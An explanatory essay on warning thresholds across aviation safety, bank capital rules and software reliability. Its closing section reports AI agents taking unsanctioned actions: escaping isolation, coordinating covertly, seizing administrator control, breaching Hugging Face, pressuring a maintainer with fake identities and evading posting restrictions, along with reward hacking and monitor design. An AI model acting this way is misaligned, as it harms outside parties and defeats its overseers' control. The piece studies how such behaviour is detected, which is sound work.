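The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which draws the helicopter routes and runs the control towers, had access to nearly all the data. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chair's statement to Congress, explains why the FAA missed the danger. The agency's air traffic branch had never used one of its two radar databases to track close encounters. The other database automatically generated 874 reports of risky operations around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but staff classed none of them as a near collision. They mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and two aircraft can pass very close under visual separation without breaking one.

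The other organisations each had less of the picture:

- PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and its own alerts, some of them months late, but could not see the radar data on close encounters.
- The Army did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Defence department policy required such a programme, but it had no funding.
- Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off an alarm in an airliner's cockpit.

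After the collision, an analysis of the FAA's radar data found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 had flown above the route's ceiling at least once. If any of these organisations had seen that figure, it might have asked why so many flights were too high.

Controllers in the tower saw the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 or removing the stretch beside the airport. They made similar proposals in later years, and members recalled getting little explanation of why senior managers had not adopted them. The group also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground. Its rules required a yearly review of the chart, but it could not produce a record of one.

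These proposals are better evidence of a missed warning than the radar counts because the controllers named the place in advance. Anyone could also have calculated the 75-foot gap from a chart and the angle of the glide path, without waiting for a near miss. Investigators compiled the radar counts after they knew where the aircraft had collided, and the FAA had no standard definition of "too close" with which to compare airports. Nobody can yet say how many airports without a collision would have had similarly alarming counts. The Independent's *NTSB chairwoman says reviewing the data after midair crash may prevent the* quotes Homendy telling Congress in 2025 that "the next accident is in the data right now". She may be right, but the data also contain many encounters that will not lead to an accident.

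The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to review its routes and data regularly or to act on recommendations. It also gives several other causes. The air traffic system relied too much on visual separation, and the helicopter's crew failed to keep clear. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. The Army had not made sure its pilots knew how far off their altimeters could be.

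The NTSB's 50 recommendations included asking the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such encounters. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame for last year’s DCA* reports that Homendy told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the FAA had started to evaluate its data but still had no simple definition of a close call. AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* describes a later National Academies review, which found that the FAA had not consistently used safety information to spot new hazards or check whether its remedies worked.

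### When a near miss looks like a success

According to Homendy, visual separation had worked so often at Reagan National that controllers came to expect it to work, which made a failure harder to notice. Staff said a "make it work" attitude had become routine. NASA's managers had reacted in much the same way to damaged O-rings before the Challenger disaster. Business professors Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley have tested this reaction in experiments.

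*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which participants, including students and NASA staff, judged the manager of a fictional spacecraft project. The manager, pressed for time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw. Some participants read that the mission went well, others that the flaw destroyed it, and others that the flaw caused a problem that would have been fatal without a lucky alignment with the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

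*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes another experiment, in which participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on or wait. They learned that a severe storm was almost certain and that driving through it had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About 75% of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

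Some of this could be sensible. Suppose a driver thinks the true risk per storm is equally likely to be 40% or 10%. After three safe crossings, the lower figure is more than three times as likely as the higher one, and the average risk falls from 25% to about 17%. But both groups said they believed the 40% figure, so the near misses had changed only how dangerous that risk felt.

Follow-up studies found the same effect with other hazards. People who read that a house had escaped damage in earlier hurricanes were less willing to protect it from the next one. But in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more cautious when a near miss came across as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it came across as one that did not happen. Managers are likely to react differently to an engineer's report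 that "the backup valve held" than to one that "we were one valve away from a fire," even if both describe the same event.

Most of these studies come from the same small group of researchers, and the participants had nothing real to lose. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the effect outside the laboratory, using the records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear sign of danger. This fits the experiments, although the records can't show what managers were thinking.

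Some people take a near miss seriously even when it ends safely. One airline pilot, whose account appears in the NTSB's final report, passed directly over a helicopter on the way into Reagan National, followed the cockpit system's instruction and landed "without further issue". The pilot still reported the encounter, noted that controllers had never mentioned the helicopter, and suggested better separation between planes and helicopters.

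### More danger or more candour

The number of near-miss reports depends on how many events occur and what share of them people report. If 100 events occur in one year and staff report 20% of them, there are 20 reports. If 60 events occur the next year and staff report half, there are 30. Reports would have risen by 50% even though events had fallen by 40%. This problem made the rising near-miss counts at the Texas City and Cherry Point refineries hard to interpret.

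In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors on eight hospital units. She expected well-led teams to make fewer errors, but units whose nurses thought better of their managers had higher recorded error rates. She attributed this to nurses on those units being more willing to talk about mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but a hospital that punished the units with the highest recorded error rates might well be punishing those that reported mistakes most honestly.

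Aviation tries to keep the share of near misses that get reported high and steady by protecting people who report them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the FAA, so that pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. Many airlines have their own schemes, in which the company, the pilots' union and the FAA review reports together. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme, and filed 520 reports about Reagan National Airport between January 2011 and August 2023.

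Protecting people who report hazards does not guarantee that they will file reports. Investigators found that the Army helicopter crews felt free to raise concerns with their commanders, yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. Homendy notes that pilots in other studies said they did not file reports because it took effort, they doubted it would change anything, and they feared the consequences. The lack of reports did not show that the Army's helicopter flights were safe.

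Radar and flight recorders help because they collect data whether or not people are willing to report what happened. If reports rise while the number of close passes on radar stays level, people are probably reporting more of what happens. If both rise, the danger has probably grown. If reports fall while the radar count stays level, there is reason to ask why people are reporting less.

Comparing two sets of reports can help estimate the total number of events where there is no radar. Suppose pilots report 60 events and controllers report 50, with 20 events appearing in both sets. The controllers reported a third of the events that the pilots did. If they also reported a third of all events, the total is 150. The estimate will be too low if both groups are more likely to report the most frightening events. Someone must also match the reports, which is harder once names and flight details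 have been removed. Some of the pilots' and controllers' reports about Reagan National may describe the same events, so the NTSB could say only that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year.

Automatically collected data also have gaps. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, says that early and later estimates of close encounters near the airport conflicted, and that investigators had to form a special group to resolve the differences. When analysts studied 366 orders to climb or descend near the airport between April 2023 and March 2025, they could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 cases. In the remaining 243, there was no sure way to tell the other crew what had happened. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off alarms in airliners.

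## Thresholds tied in advance to an action

The FAA had never defined how close was too close for helicopters and airliners near Reagan National Airport, so no one had to move the helicopter route, however many close encounters occurred. Bank regulators and large computing companies try to avoid this problem by deciding how to respond before a warning comes. They choose an indicator, set a threshold, prescribe an action, give someone the authority to impose it, and keep a record of exceptions. The NRC's colour codes for reactors work similarly, and AI developers have published thresholds for their own models.

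| Part | Bank capital | Online service |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Borrowing relative to the size of the economy | Share of requests that fail |
| Threshold | 2 percentage points above the long-term trend | 0.1% over 30 days |
| Action | Banks hold more capital | Engineers stop releasing new features |
| Authority | National regulator | The company's technology chief, if teams disagree |
| Record of exceptions | Public explanation | Written review of each override |

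If one part is missing, the rest may be useless. In 2021, software at Google calculated from faulty data that an important internal service needed far less computing capacity than it was using. The software delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could stop it. But nobody received a notice that the cut was pending, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect, according to an article by Google engineers that USENIX published in December 2024.

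### The noise-to-signal ratio

To set a threshold, someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each true one. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*, proposed a method that economists still use. They tracked a range of economic indicators and treated any that crossed its threshold as a signal that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Each past month then falls into one of four groups:

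| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is

[B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)].

The noise-to-signal ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the sensitivity, counting each month as a case. An alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by the inverse of this ratio, so a signal with a ratio of 0.2 multiplies the odds by five, and one with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In a sample of 20 countries, government credit ratings had ratios above 1 for both currency and banking crises.

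The best indicator of currency crises was an unusually high real exchange rate, meaning that a country's goods had become expensive compared with those of other countries. Its noise-to-signal ratio was 0.19, and its first signal came on average about 17 months before the crisis. About two-thirds of its signals were followed by a crisis within two years. That share was high partly because about 28% of the months in the data fell within two years before a crisis, and with the same ratio it would be much lower for rarer failures.

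Choosing the threshold with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio can be a mistake. A strict threshold that signals in 10% of the months before a crisis and 1% of other months has a ratio of 0.1. A looser threshold that signals in 80% and 16% of those months, respectively, has a ratio of 0.2, but would be much more useful to a government that could respond cheaply.

The method did less well on new crises. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that it anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises but had several weaknesses. A later review, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, lists a high false alarm rate and an inability to predict when crises would occur.

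### Turning a credit boom into bank capital

After the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, agreed a package of rules called Basel III. One of them concerns capital, the money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. Under this rule, regulators can make banks build up an extra buffer of capital when lending grows unusually fast, and let them use it when losses arrive. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out three steps for calculating a suggested buffer:

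1. Divide all borrowing by households and non-financial businesses by the country's GDP.
2. Subtract the long-term trend of this ratio. The difference is the credit gap.
3. If the gap is below 2 percentage points, the buffer is zero. If it is 10 or more, the buffer is 2.5% of the bank's assets, weighted by their risk. In between, the buffer is 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8.

The trend comes from a standard tool called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If yₜ is the credit ratio in quarter t, the filter finds the trend τₜ that minimises

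Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]².

The first sum keeps the trend close to the data and the second keeps it smooth. The Committee sets λ at 400,000, which makes the trend very smooth, and uses only the data available at each date.

Applying the rule to British figures from before the crisis, which the Committee dates to the third quarter of 2007, gives these results:

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
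|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 122.7 | 121.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the crisis. Regulators give banks up to 12 months to raise the extra capital, so British banks could have had nearly the full buffer in place by mid-2007.

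The gap does not help regulators decide when to let banks use the buffer. In early 2009, when banks badly needed the money, the gap was still far above 10, partly because GDP was shrinking. The Committee therefore tells regulators to release the buffer promptly in times of stress, based on other evidence.

### How well the credit gap predicts crises

The Committee lists the gap before 24 banking crises. It averaged more than 2 points in the third year before 18 of them and in the final year before 19. That is a sensitivity of 75% to 79%, with a useful lead time. But the Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 partly because they fitted these crises, so the rule would probably do worse on new ones.

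Three of the five misses in the final year were Germany, Japan and Switzerland in 2007–08. The Committee classes these as crises that came from international exposures. A bank can lose heavily on foreign loans while domestic borrowing is below its trend, as it was in Germany and Japan, so a measure of domestic credit would not be expected to detect such losses.

Later studies by economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, estimated the gap's AUC at roughly 0.8 for horizons of two to five years. If the gap follows bell curves of equal width before crises and at other times, catching 75% of crises at that AUC means a false alarm rate of about 30%. In a country where 12% of quarters fall within three years before a crisis, about one alarm in four would be correct. Those odds may justify a modest capital requirement, but they would not justify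 closing banks.

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) raise a more technical objection in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They recalculated the American gap with later data and found revisions as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from the trend, because its latest point has to be estimated without later data. A regulator might therefore raise the buffer in response to a gap that disappears once the trend is re-estimated.

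The BIS replied in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* that many criticisms had merit, but that some misunderstood the purpose of the buffer and the indicator. It maintained that the gap was a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. The size of the revisions matters less than it first seems, because the Committee tested the version of the trend that uses only earlier data, and a regulator needs to know whether that version signals crises in advance.

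Another weakness of the trend is that a long boom raises it too. In Britain, it rose by about 0.3 points a quarter in 1999 and by more than 2 points a quarter in early 2009. After a large boom, the trend may be so high that the next boom has to last for years before a gap appears.

Studies of the 2008 crisis also gave poor results for early warning in general. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel (2009) examined more than 60 possible causes in 107 countries. They could not link most of the commonly cited ones to how badly each country suffered, even though they knew the outcome when they fitted the model. A real warning system would also have to predict the timing. *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* was less negative, finding that countries with larger foreign currency reserves in 2007 tended to suffer less. Both studies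 measured damage to whole economies, so neither directly tests whether the credit gap precedes banking crises.

Some regulators now rely less on the signal. The Bank of England aims for a buffer of about 2% even when risks look normal. It cut the buffer to zero when the pandemic struck in March 2020 and raised it to 2% in July 2023. Holding a buffer in normal times costs banks money every year, but it is already in place if a crisis comes without warning.

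### Error budgets

Companies that run large online services have an easier statistical problem, because they can count millions of requests and see many small failures. They first set a reliability target, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. The service may then be unavailable for 0.1% of the 43,200 minutes in that period, or 43.2 minutes, which is called its error budget. Measured in requests, the error budget for a service that receives a million requests in the period is 1,000 failures.

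The burn rate is how fast a service uses up its error budget:

burn rate = share of requests that fail / share allowed to fail.

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. At 14.4, when 1.44% of requests fail, one hour uses 14.4/720 of the budget, or 2%, and the whole budget is gone in 50 hours. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends these starting points:

| Period | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
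|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 6 hours | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer immediately |
| 3 days | 1 | 10% | Deal with it in working hours |

Simpler alarms sound too often or miss serious failures. If an alarm sounds whenever errors exceed 0.1% over ten minutes, engineers could get 144 alarms a day and still meet the monthly target. An alarm that waits for ten minutes of continuous errors would never sound for a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, although each failure uses almost 12% of the month's error budget. Google also suggests checking a second, shorter period so that the alarm stops soon after the problem does.

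These alarms deal with an outage in progress, but the error budget also affects what happens over the following weeks. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), written by a Google engineer, sets out rules for an imaginary game service. If the service has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks, the team stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults until the service meets its target again. The policy freezes changes because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. After any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must write a review that includes at least one top-priority repair.

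The choice of period affects how severe a freeze is. If the budget resets on the first of each month, a team that exhausts it on day 1 faces a month-long freeze, while a team that exhausts it on day 28 may face almost none. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, recommend a rolling 30-day period instead. They also warn that if developers keep writing new features during a freeze, all the changes go out together afterwards and can cause trouble. Google has come to expect an unusually bad week after its holiday freezes.

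### Overload that outlasts its cause

An error budget measures failures that users have already experienced. When small failures build up gradually, it can serve as a warning of worse ones. But a single surge of traffic can cause a long outage even in a service that has its whole budget left.

In a metastable failure, a system stays overloaded after the original trigger has gone because the overload sustains itself. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, identified 22 probable cases at 11 organisations, including at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over ten years. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22 cases. When a server responds slowly, other computers resend their requests, which slows it further.

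*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend a request if they get no answer within four steps. The server recovered from a small surge, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit, even though demand had returned to 30.

A rough calculation puts the limit at a queue of 140 requests, which the server needs four steps to work through. If the queue is shorter, new requests get an answer in time, and the server uses its spare capacity to clear five waiting requests at each step. If the queue is longer, every new request arrives at least twice, so the server receives at least 60 requests a step and can handle only 35.

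Before the surge, no requests fail and the error budget is full. After it, an engineer who checks only customer demand will find it normal. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load fell. The failures Huang and colleagues studied most commonly lasted four to ten hours. A complete outage of that length would use up the downtime that a 99.9% target allows in about 6 to 14 months.

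A release freeze is also the wrong action once such a failure has begun, because in most cases engineers had to turn away some of the traffic before the system could recover. A freeze might prevent some triggers, since about 45% of those in the study came from engineering mistakes, such as faulty software or settings. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to change the design, for example by having the server answer original requests before repeated ones.

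Measuring recovery time might give an earlier warning. In the simulated server, a queue of 100 requests clears in 20 steps when demand is 30, but takes 100 steps when demand is 34. An engineer could time the recovery after any small surge and set a limit on it. Recovery slows in the same way before some losses of stability, but this slowing does not warn of sudden faults. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second, and a cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of the traffic. The service can then handle 3,000 requests a second. Recovery may look healthy until the cache fails and the database receives ten times its limit. To detect that risk, the engineer would need to monitor how far demand exceeds what the database could handle alone.

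It is uncertain whether such measures would work on real services. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) introduced the general framework in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* and wrote that nothing in the past points to the possibility of these failures. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also found cases that don't look like overload, including a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

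### Fixed rules or judgement

The case for a fixed rule is that warnings tend to come when acting on them is most unwelcome. During a credit boom, banks, borrowers and politicians are all doing well, so a regulator who demands more capital seems obstructive. A software team may exhaust its error budget a week before a launch. People can agree on a rule more easily beforehand, when nobody knows whom it will hurt. A rule also shifts the burden of proof. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that it was unsafe to fly, whereas a firm temperature limit would have required managers to show that it was safe.

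The case for judgement is that no threshold fits every situation. The credit-to-GDP ratio rises if GDP falls, even when nobody is borrowing more, and the Basel Committee says following the guide may then be wrong. If a data centre loses power, freezing the releases of every team that uses it does little good. Automatic actions can also make things worse in conditions their designers did not expect, as happened in the Iberian blackout when relays cut off customers.

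People can also get around a fixed rule. If the credit gap counted only bank loans, lending could move to companies that aren't banks without lowering the risk. The Committee therefore counts all borrowing, whoever the lender is.

Both industries set a default action but allow exceptions if they are explained or reviewed. Bank regulators may set a different buffer from the suggested one but must explain the choice publicly. Hilton and colleagues describe a "silver bullet", which lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. It can be used only rarely, and each use counts as a failure that requires a written review. Google Cloud describes a gradual response to an unexplained outage, in which engineers first investigate and pause new features only if they still have no explanation after a week.

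This compromise is better than either extreme, provided someone senior reads the explanations. It leaves room for judgement and creates a record of how people use that judgement. It can also make caution easier than leniency. Under Basel III, for example, a bank's home regulator may demand a larger buffer for its foreign loans than the host country does, but not a smaller one.

### Signs of erosion in the record

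A rule of this kind produces evidence about the people who apply it. Each time the indicator crosses the threshold, the organisation either takes the agreed action or does something else. An auditor can look for three patterns:

| Pattern | What to count | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold loosened after a breach | Breaches under the original threshold | The old limit was stricter than users needed |
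| Repeated exemptions | Exemptions as a share of breaches | The rule covers cases it should not |
| Action not taken | Breaches with no action by the deadline | The problem had already gone away |

Loosening a threshold can hide a problem. Suppose a service fails for 60 minutes every month. With a target of 99.9%, it breaches its limit every month. If managers lower the target to 99.5%, the limit becomes 216 minutes and the breaches stop. An auditor can detect this by applying the old threshold to the new data. Google advises lowering a target if users would be just as happy, so the auditor should also ask what evidence of this the managers had before the change.

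Exemptions need to be measured as a share of breaches. If a team has two exemptions in ten breaches one year and three in four the next, the count rises by only one, but the rate rises from 20% to 75%. Even that increase could be due to chance. If the five exemptions were spread at random across the 14 breaches, three or more would fall in the second year about 10% of the time.

There is little evidence on whether these patterns predict failure. The American savings and loan crisis is the most suggestive case in banking. As high interest rates wiped out the capital of savings institutions, federal regulators lowered their minimum capital requirement from 5% to 4% in 1980 and to 3% in 1982. Many insolvent institutions stayed open, and some took bigger risks. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion, and in 1991 Congress required regulators to take specific actions when a bank's capital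 falls to set levels. But the regulators had lowered the threshold because the industry was already in trouble. An outsider who noticed the change would have learned something useful about the regulators' unwillingness to act, but would not have discovered a hidden danger.

A single exemption is a weak signal, as NASA's waivers for the booster seals showed. No well-known study compares later outages at services whose managers often override an error-budget freeze with those at services whose managers rarely do.

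A large computing company could do that study quickly. Suppose it runs 1,000 services, 200 of them had an exemption in one quarter, and 10% of all services have a serious outage in the next. If an exemption doubled the risk of an outage, the company would have about a 90% chance of detecting the effect with this data, whereas refineries would need decades of records. The company would have to compare services with similar past reliability, because services that often breach their budgets have more opportunities to receive exemptions and would have more outages even without them.

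The exceptions log may be incomplete, since the people who grant exceptions often write it. An empty log may mean that everyone obeyed the release freeze or that nobody recorded the releases that broke it. Software companies can check, because the systems that install new versions usually record the time of each release automatically. An auditor can see how many of the releases made during a freeze appear in the log.

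## Warning signs in the behaviour of deployed AI systems

AI companies also keep automatic logs, which can be far more detailed than a list of software releases. Many AI services now run agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps. An agent's log can include every action it took, the result of each, and the reasoning the model wrote along the way. A large AI service can record millions of actions in a short time. Collecting this data is easier than deciding what counts as normal when the developer replaces the model every few months, or finding out which changes lead to harm.

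Operators can compute at least five measures from these logs. One of them counts unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside what the operators authorised.

| Measure | Calculation | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Difference between two sets of requests or replies | An earlier period with the same model |
| Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one, divided by all runs | The same tasks, permissions and safeguards |
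| Human interventions | Actions that people stop, divided by actions they review | How many bad actions the reviewers usually catch |
| Test recognition | Share of replies in which the model treats the situation as a test | The same share in real use |
| Readable reasoning | Share of known misbehaviour that a monitor catches with the reasoning in view | The share it catches from the actions alone |

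### Drift in requests and replies

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that model drift can degrade an AI system's performance over time. They distinguish overseers who correct single outputs as they appear from those who look for drift across many tasks. The second group needs a statistic, because a gradual change is almost impossible to see by reading replies one at a time.

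Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble those in the data behind a credit model. It works on requests to an AI service as well. An analyst sorts the requests into categories, then compares each category's share in a baseline period, p, with its share now, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p).

For an imaginary coding assistant, the calculation might look like this:

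| Kind of request | Baseline | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write new code | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Explain code | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Fix an error | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Test security | 5% | 15% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.132 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this is a moderate shift. These thresholds don't correspond to any particular risk of harm. The extra security requests could come from criminals or from one new customer with a large security team. Chance also raises the PSI in small samples. With four categories and 100 requests in each period, it averages about 0.06 even if nothing has changed.

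An analyst can compute the same index for replies, grouped, for example, by length or by the tool the agent used. If the replies change while the requests stay the same, the cause is more likely the model or its instructions than the users.

The PSI is nearly useless for detecting changes in rare behaviour. If the share of replies containing an unsanctioned action rises from 1 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000, the PSI is only 0.0002. Ordinary variation in other behaviour would hide this tenfold increase in the behaviour the operator most wants to know about, so unsanctioned actions need to be counted separately.

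### Ten runs out of 122

The best public count of unsanctioned actions by AI agents so far comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

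Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. That is too imprecise for tracking change. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the 5% significance level. The number of runs needed in each of the two samples is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Detecting a doubling from 8.2% to 16.4% would take about 250 runs before the change, twice as many as AISI had, and another 250 after it.

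The real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes independent runs and some of these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued were part of a single sustained effort.

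The rate also depends on which models AISI tested. The split below follows from AISI's figures, since GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one of the ten runs and Mythos 5 for the other nine.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five others | – | 44 | 0 |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 in all 122 runs, the same rate would have given about 26 cases. Someone comparing overall rates from two rounds of testing could mistake a change in the choice of models for a change in their behaviour. If the runs were independent, the gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But agents copied from one another, so the evidence is weaker.

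None of these figures is a rate for deployed systems. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters developers normally use to block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope.

After a separate incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task. It found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and software of its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If AISI's rate fell by the same factor, which nobody has tested, it would be about 0.08%, and detecting a doubling of that rate would take nearly 29,000 runs in each sample.

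### What came before the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI.

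The technical report that OpenAI published in August lists what had happened earlier in its research systems:

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to a shared software store, the first known case | Apparently nobody |
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in the store | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Agents use the store to reach the internet | An internal team, at around this time |
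| 27 June | A security tool detects agents probing the research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The store fails under the agents' activity | Responders, who found that agents had gained administrator control |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nobody |

OpenAI staff saw warning signs about 46, 14 and 6 days before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed and failed to act on several of them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some could have triggered an earlier response.

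The signs were strongest on 5 July. By then agents had taken control of a shared system, which is much further from normal than leaving a note. The responders took the store offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents used it to reach the internet again, because the repair had closed one route without addressing whatever made them look for routes.

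The reliability of the earlier signs is unknown. OpenAI has not published how often agents probe a network or leave notes without then causing a breach, and such behaviour may be common. The company says reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, is a problem in all current leading language models. A rule that stopped every test at the first sign of reward hacking might therefore stop most tests. OpenAI also searched its records after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

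No one outside OpenAI has checked most of this history. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigators' account gives a formal start date of 26 June, but almost all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

In 2026, OpenAI let some staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. It paused this use after seeing failures that its tests before deployment had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In one case, the model had been told to post a result only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions so that it could post the result publicly. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them.

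The company then built a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look acceptable on its own even when the sequence does not. For example, suppose one kind of action is three times as common in runs that end badly as in other runs. One such action raises the odds of a bad ending from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, which few people would act on. Five of them, if independent, raise the odds to 243 in 10,000, or about 1 in 41.

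OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But this kind of monitoring had focused on staff using models for coding, not on research tests like the one that led to the breach. OpenAI now believes that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company may well be right, but it tested the monitor on a case it already understood and gives no false alarm rate. People had also received alerts on 27 June and 5 July, so another alert would have helped only if it had led someone to stop the test.

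### Tasks that nobody can solve

Much of this behaviour occurred on tasks that were, or seemed, impossible. In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model has ever solved 198 (22%) of the hacking test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agents that left the first notes in May were also missing a file they needed, and some of AISI's agents wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed.

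OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to use the message board as tasks got harder and as they did more reasoning. Someone running agents could therefore record whether any model has ever completed the task and how long the agent has been working on it. An alarm for every unsolved task would go off too often, because such tasks made up more than a fifth of the test. It makes more sense to remove or repair them in advance. That would not fully solve the problem, since some of AISI's agents behaved in the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

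### Near misses by an opponent that tries again

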